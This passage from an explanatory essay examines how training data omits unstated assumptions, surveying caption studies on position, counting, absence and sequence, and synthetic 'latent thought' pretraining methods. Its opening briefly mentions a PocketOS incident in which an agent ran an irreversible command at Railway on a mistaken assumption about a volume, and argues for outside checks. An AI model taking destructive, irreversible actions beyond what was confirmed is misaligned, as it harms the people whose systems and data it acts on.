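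Developers can require an outside check before an agent takes an action that can't be undone. CAR-bench requires a user's confirmation before an agent sends an email, and Kirmayr and colleagues expect real cars to check safety-critical actions with separate software as well. At PocketOS, a similar check at Railway could have delayed the command regardless of the agent's assumptions about the volume.

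## Adding the unstated parts to training data

When a user adds a missing assumption to a prompt, or an agent asks the right question, that helps with only one task. Developers could instead add the missing information to the training data, so that the model learns it and nobody has to supply it for each task. They would first need to know what is missing. Nobody can list what the writer left out of most text, but developers can find what a photo caption omits by comparing it with the photograph.

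### What captions leave out

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues argue from Grice's maxims that image captions will rarely mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what comes before and after. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report that 37 people are standing behind a field. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there were six or just a group.

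The researchers checked this in collections that developers use to train vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. They searched for words such as "left of", "seven", "not" and "before", then read samples of the matches to see how many described something in the picture. "Jeans under $25", for instance, contains "under" but doesn't describe a position. The table gives their estimates of how many entries in each collection contain a real description.

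| Collection | Position | Number | Absence | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO, captions by paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo's training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The 0.1% figure for position is probably too low, because the search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, so we can't tell from these counts whether a model could learn the skills from such data.

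The researchers therefore tested the models with questions that people answered perfectly. Ten models trained on these open collections averaged 54 points below people. Six versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, averaged about 64 points below, while the best version of Molmo was 27 points below. On questions about absence, the CLIP models scored 12% to 16%, lower than the 25% expected from guessing. Each of these questions offered four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", and three of them denied something true of the object, so a model that ignored "not" would prefer the wrong captions.

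Across 32 CLIP models, more training data and larger models didn't improve scores on position or sequence, and barely improved them on absence. Counting scores improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores, with counting falling from 43% to 23%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but that doesn't explain the drop in counting. The counting pictures originally came from LAION, which may have favored the model trained only on LAION's English captions.

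The researchers acknowledge that their trends could break down at much larger scales, and some of their results fit the pattern poorly. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 62% on position, compared with 38% for the smaller one. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 98% on position and 97% on sequence, though only 65% on absence. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, so its success could come from scale, from data collected for the purpose, or from both. The evidence that scale doesn't help is strong for CLIP but much weaker for vision-language models in general.

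### Why color may be easier

Liu and colleagues found that larger text-only models overcame a reporting bias about color. Kamath and colleagues suggest that color is easier to learn because it combines with different objects in the same way. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to horses. But a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam, so examples of one teach a model little about the other.

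This explanation fits sequence better than position. "Left of" describes much the same arrangement whether the objects are cups or dogs, yet the CLIP models scored close to chance on position. The researchers explain those scores separately, saying that annotators avoid "left" and "right" because it is unclear whose left they mean.

The two sets of results are also hard to compare. A model can learn once that bananas are yellow, but it has to check each picture to see whether the cup is left of the plate. The CLIP models are small, with roughly a billion parameters at most, and text-only models of that size still showed the color bias. Neither experiment tests whether the way colors combine caused the difference.

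### Asking people for what they omit

People supply the missing details when asked. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing collections, including PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of detail. The table shows how many of the 100 captions included each kind.

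| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, which requests none of these | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, which requests position and number | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo, which requests position and number | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| The researchers' own, which request all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions produced two to three times as many descriptions of position as COCO's, and a little under twice as many counts. Asking for one kind of detail did little to increase the others. Requiring longer captions didn't fully replace specific requests. When annotators had to write captions of at least 50 words for 50 of the photographs, ten captions mentioned position and 25 gave a number, about the same shares as with specific requests for those details, but none mentioned absence or sequence.

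To test whether such data would improve a model, the researchers fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, matching the share of captions with counts that their own instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples. The gain is modest, and the added examples came from an existing set of counting questions rather than from newly written captions. The experiment therefore shows that counting data improves counting, but not that better instructions to annotators would produce a better model. The researchers lacked the resources to collect a full training set using their instructions.

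Annotators also had to be told what to include, so this remedy works only for omissions that somebody has already noticed.

### Writing common knowledge down

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write down what people leave out. Work on it lasted far longer than the planned decade, and developers built today's language models without it.

For ATOMIC, a 2019 collection, many paid contributors shared similar work, writing down what people would normally infer from everyday events. If one person compliments another, for example, the first probably wants to be nice and the second will probably feel flattered. That year, researchers fine-tuned a language model, COMET, on this collection so that it could write such inferences about events the contributors hadn't covered.

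*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* credits these collections with overcoming reporting bias in text. They may have helped the models of their time, but the color results suggest that later progress may have come from scale, since GPT-3 and PaLM improved as they grew, without fine-tuning on a list of colors.

Researchers still use a form of COMET's approach, but they now ask a general-purpose model for the missing knowledge when a task needs it. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) gave two models pairs of sentences and asked for the everyday knowledge that connects them. In one pair, a woman has a very big grin in the first sentence and has supposedly been shot in the second. The connecting knowledge is that people who have been shot usually look hurt or distressed.

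OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote an acceptable statement for 64% of pairs based on picture captions and 57% of a harder set, compared with 44% and 38% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures may understate the models' knowledge, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each statement's helpfulness and the researchers accepted only scores of 9 or 10 out of 10. A true but unhelpful statement would have failed.

Adding the statements to the prompt helped with some pairs and hurt with others. On the caption pairs, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at recognizing contradictions rose from 48% to 69%. But when the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. As with the prompts that made models look for hidden constraints, the extra background knowledge led the model to infer connections that weren't there.

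### Writing out the reasoning behind a text

Developers can also have a model insert the missing knowledge into ordinary documents where the writers left it out. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat written text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They split web pages about mathematics into short passages and had GPT-4o-mini write "latent thoughts" to go before each one, including "missing background knowledge" and the reasoning behind each claim. Where one writer told readers to shift their data so that the average was zero, GPT-4o-mini explained what would go wrong otherwise.

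The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of this text plus the thoughts. They compared it with models trained in other ways on the same budget of about 8 billion tokens. The math benchmark MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
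| About 17 times as much original text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Rephrased versions | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Rephrased versions with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original text with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training on the thoughts helped more than training on 17 times as much real text. But some of the gain came from practice at thinking before answering. The model's MATH score fell to 20.3% when it had to write its reasoning as ordinary text instead of as a latent thought.

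GPT-4o-mini is also much stronger than TinyLlama, so the small model may simply have been learning from a better one. To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues developed a procedure in which the model writes its own thoughts:

1. They train TinyLlama on a smaller set of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. Each thought comes either before its passage, which teaches the model to use thoughts for prediction, or after it, which teaches the model to infer the thought behind a passage.
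2. The model reads each passage $X$ in a larger collection and writes four possible thoughts, $Z_1$ to $Z_4$.
3. The procedure gives each thought a weight and picks one at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
4. The researchers train the original TinyLlama again on the larger collection with the chosen thoughts, then return to step 2 with the improved model.

The weight of a thought is

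$$w_k=\frac{p(Z_k)\,p(X\mid Z_k)}{q(Z_k\mid X)}$$

where every probability also depends on the text before the passage. Here $p(Z_k)$ is how likely the thought was before the model saw the passage, and $p(X\mid Z_k)$ is how likely the thought makes the passage. Dividing by $q(Z_k\mid X)$, the probability that the model writes this thought after reading the passage, corrects for thoughts that it produces too readily.

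The procedure favors thoughts that explain the text over thoughts that merely repeat it. Suppose a story mentions that Ann's dog has been indoors all day, and the next sentence says that she left the party early. The thought "dogs need to go out" might have a probability of 0.1 beforehand and give the next sentence a probability of 0.2, for a product of 0.02. The thought "Ann will leave early" raises the sentence's probability to 0.9, but if the thought had a probability of only 0.001 beforehand, the product is 0.0009. If the model is equally likely to write either thought, the procedure will choose the first about 96% of the time.

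MATH scores rose over three rounds of this procedure, and over four when the researchers fine-tuned each model on similar problems before testing it. The models did better than ones trained for as long on the original text alone. Choosing from eight candidate thoughts worked better than choosing from four. But GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds unless the researchers fine-tuned the models for that benchmark. The models also became worse at predicting general web text, perhaps because they had trained on so much mathematics.

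Later experiments used larger or less specialized datasets. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write an expert's thoughts about each document and added them to the end of it. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text with these thoughts included. It averaged 43.9% on five tests, compared with 26.2% for a model trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text. They estimate that the thoughts cut the number of tokens needed for a given score to a third. But they instructed Qwen to "Skip trivial details", which would presumably exclude obvious facts, such as that dogs need exercise.

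Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used general web pages and measured how well a 300-million-parameter model predicted other real web pages, which tests background assumptions better than mathematics problems do. Llama 3.1 8B either rephrased each page 32 times or inserted reasoning at 32 points in it. The researchers estimate that a model trained only on real pages would need 1.48 times as many to match one trained with the rephrased versions, and 1.80 times as many to match one trained with the inserted reasoning.

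*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective method. It adds a note before each sentence that is hard to predict but that a reader could infer from the preceding text. It keeps the note only if the note makes the following text easier to predict without giving it away. A 680-million-parameter model trained partly on such text gained up to 2.07 points on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but lost 1.8 to 2.7 points on programming tests. The researchers suspect that notes in plain English interrupted the program code. They trained only one model with the notes and one without, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

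### Can a model write down what it doesn't know?

There is an obvious objection to all these methods, which is that a model can write out only the assumptions it already has. If it has never learned that dogs need to go out, it won't add that to the story about Ann. Information theory has a formal version of the objection, which Kim and colleagues discuss. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the original text, and $T$ the text that a model writes after learning only from $D$. Then

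$$I(W;T)\le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The new text can't contain more information about the world than the original did.

But the inequality limits only how much information the text contains, and training never extracts all of it. A student can learn from a worked solution even if every step follows from rules she already knows. The model that writes the thoughts also has an advantage because it has read the next passage, and it is easier to explain why Ann left early than to predict that she would.

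Several results suggest that the thoughts do more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that did better on nine of ten tests than the model that wrote the thoughts in its training data, though the two were fine-tuned differently and aren't strictly comparable. In another of their experiments, thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter writer helped a Llama model more than thoughts from a 7-billion-parameter writer on six of eight tests. Kim and colleagues used a writer much stronger than the model they trained, but the gains grew when they trained a model five times larger, whereas they should have shrunk if they came mainly from the writer's greater knowledge.

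*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a related method in which a model writes new documents to improve its own pretraining, without using a stronger model. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work found that this method worked better than training on the original documents alone.

Other results show limits to what a model can gain this way. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on their own answers to logic puzzles. The accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters hardly improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while that of a model with 4 billion rose by almost a third. The paper suggests that a model has to be right about 30% of the time before its own answers are useful for training. Ruan and colleagues' model likewise needed thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini to get started.

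A model that already reasons well may not benefit from added thoughts, even when a stronger model writes the thoughts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b add thoughts to web text and trained two models on the result. The table shows both models' GSM8K scores.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.2% | 90.7% |
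| After ordinary text | 15.6% | 82.2% |
| After text with thoughts | 40.8% | 63.9% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 67.0% | 89.1% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded a model when its own thoughts led to a continuation that matched the real text. It restored most of Qwen's lost score on this test and made the model slightly better than before on difficult science questions. Training on ordinary text also lowered Qwen's score, so the thoughts can't be the only cause of the decline. But the results are consistent with the idea that written-out reasoning mainly teaches a way of reasoning, which Llama lacked and Qwen already had.

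The objection therefore seems wrong about skills and largely right about missing facts. Writing out the steps can make a model better at using what it knows and at working out what a text implies. None of these experiments shows a model supplying an everyday assumption it didn't already have, and most of the test questions were about mathematics or science.

A model can also add false assumptions. GPT-4 wrote many of the picture descriptions in LLaVA-1.5's training data, and Kamath and colleagues found that they often gave the wrong number of objects or put an object on the wrong side. People could catch these errors by looking at the pictures, but ordinary text has no pictures to check against. Suppose a novel set in Madrid mentions that a woman called an ambulance, and a model adds that she dialed 911. The right number is 112, but if the novel never mentions the number, both versions predict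 the next sentence equally well. Ruan and colleagues' weights would then not favor the right one, and the next model would train on the American number.
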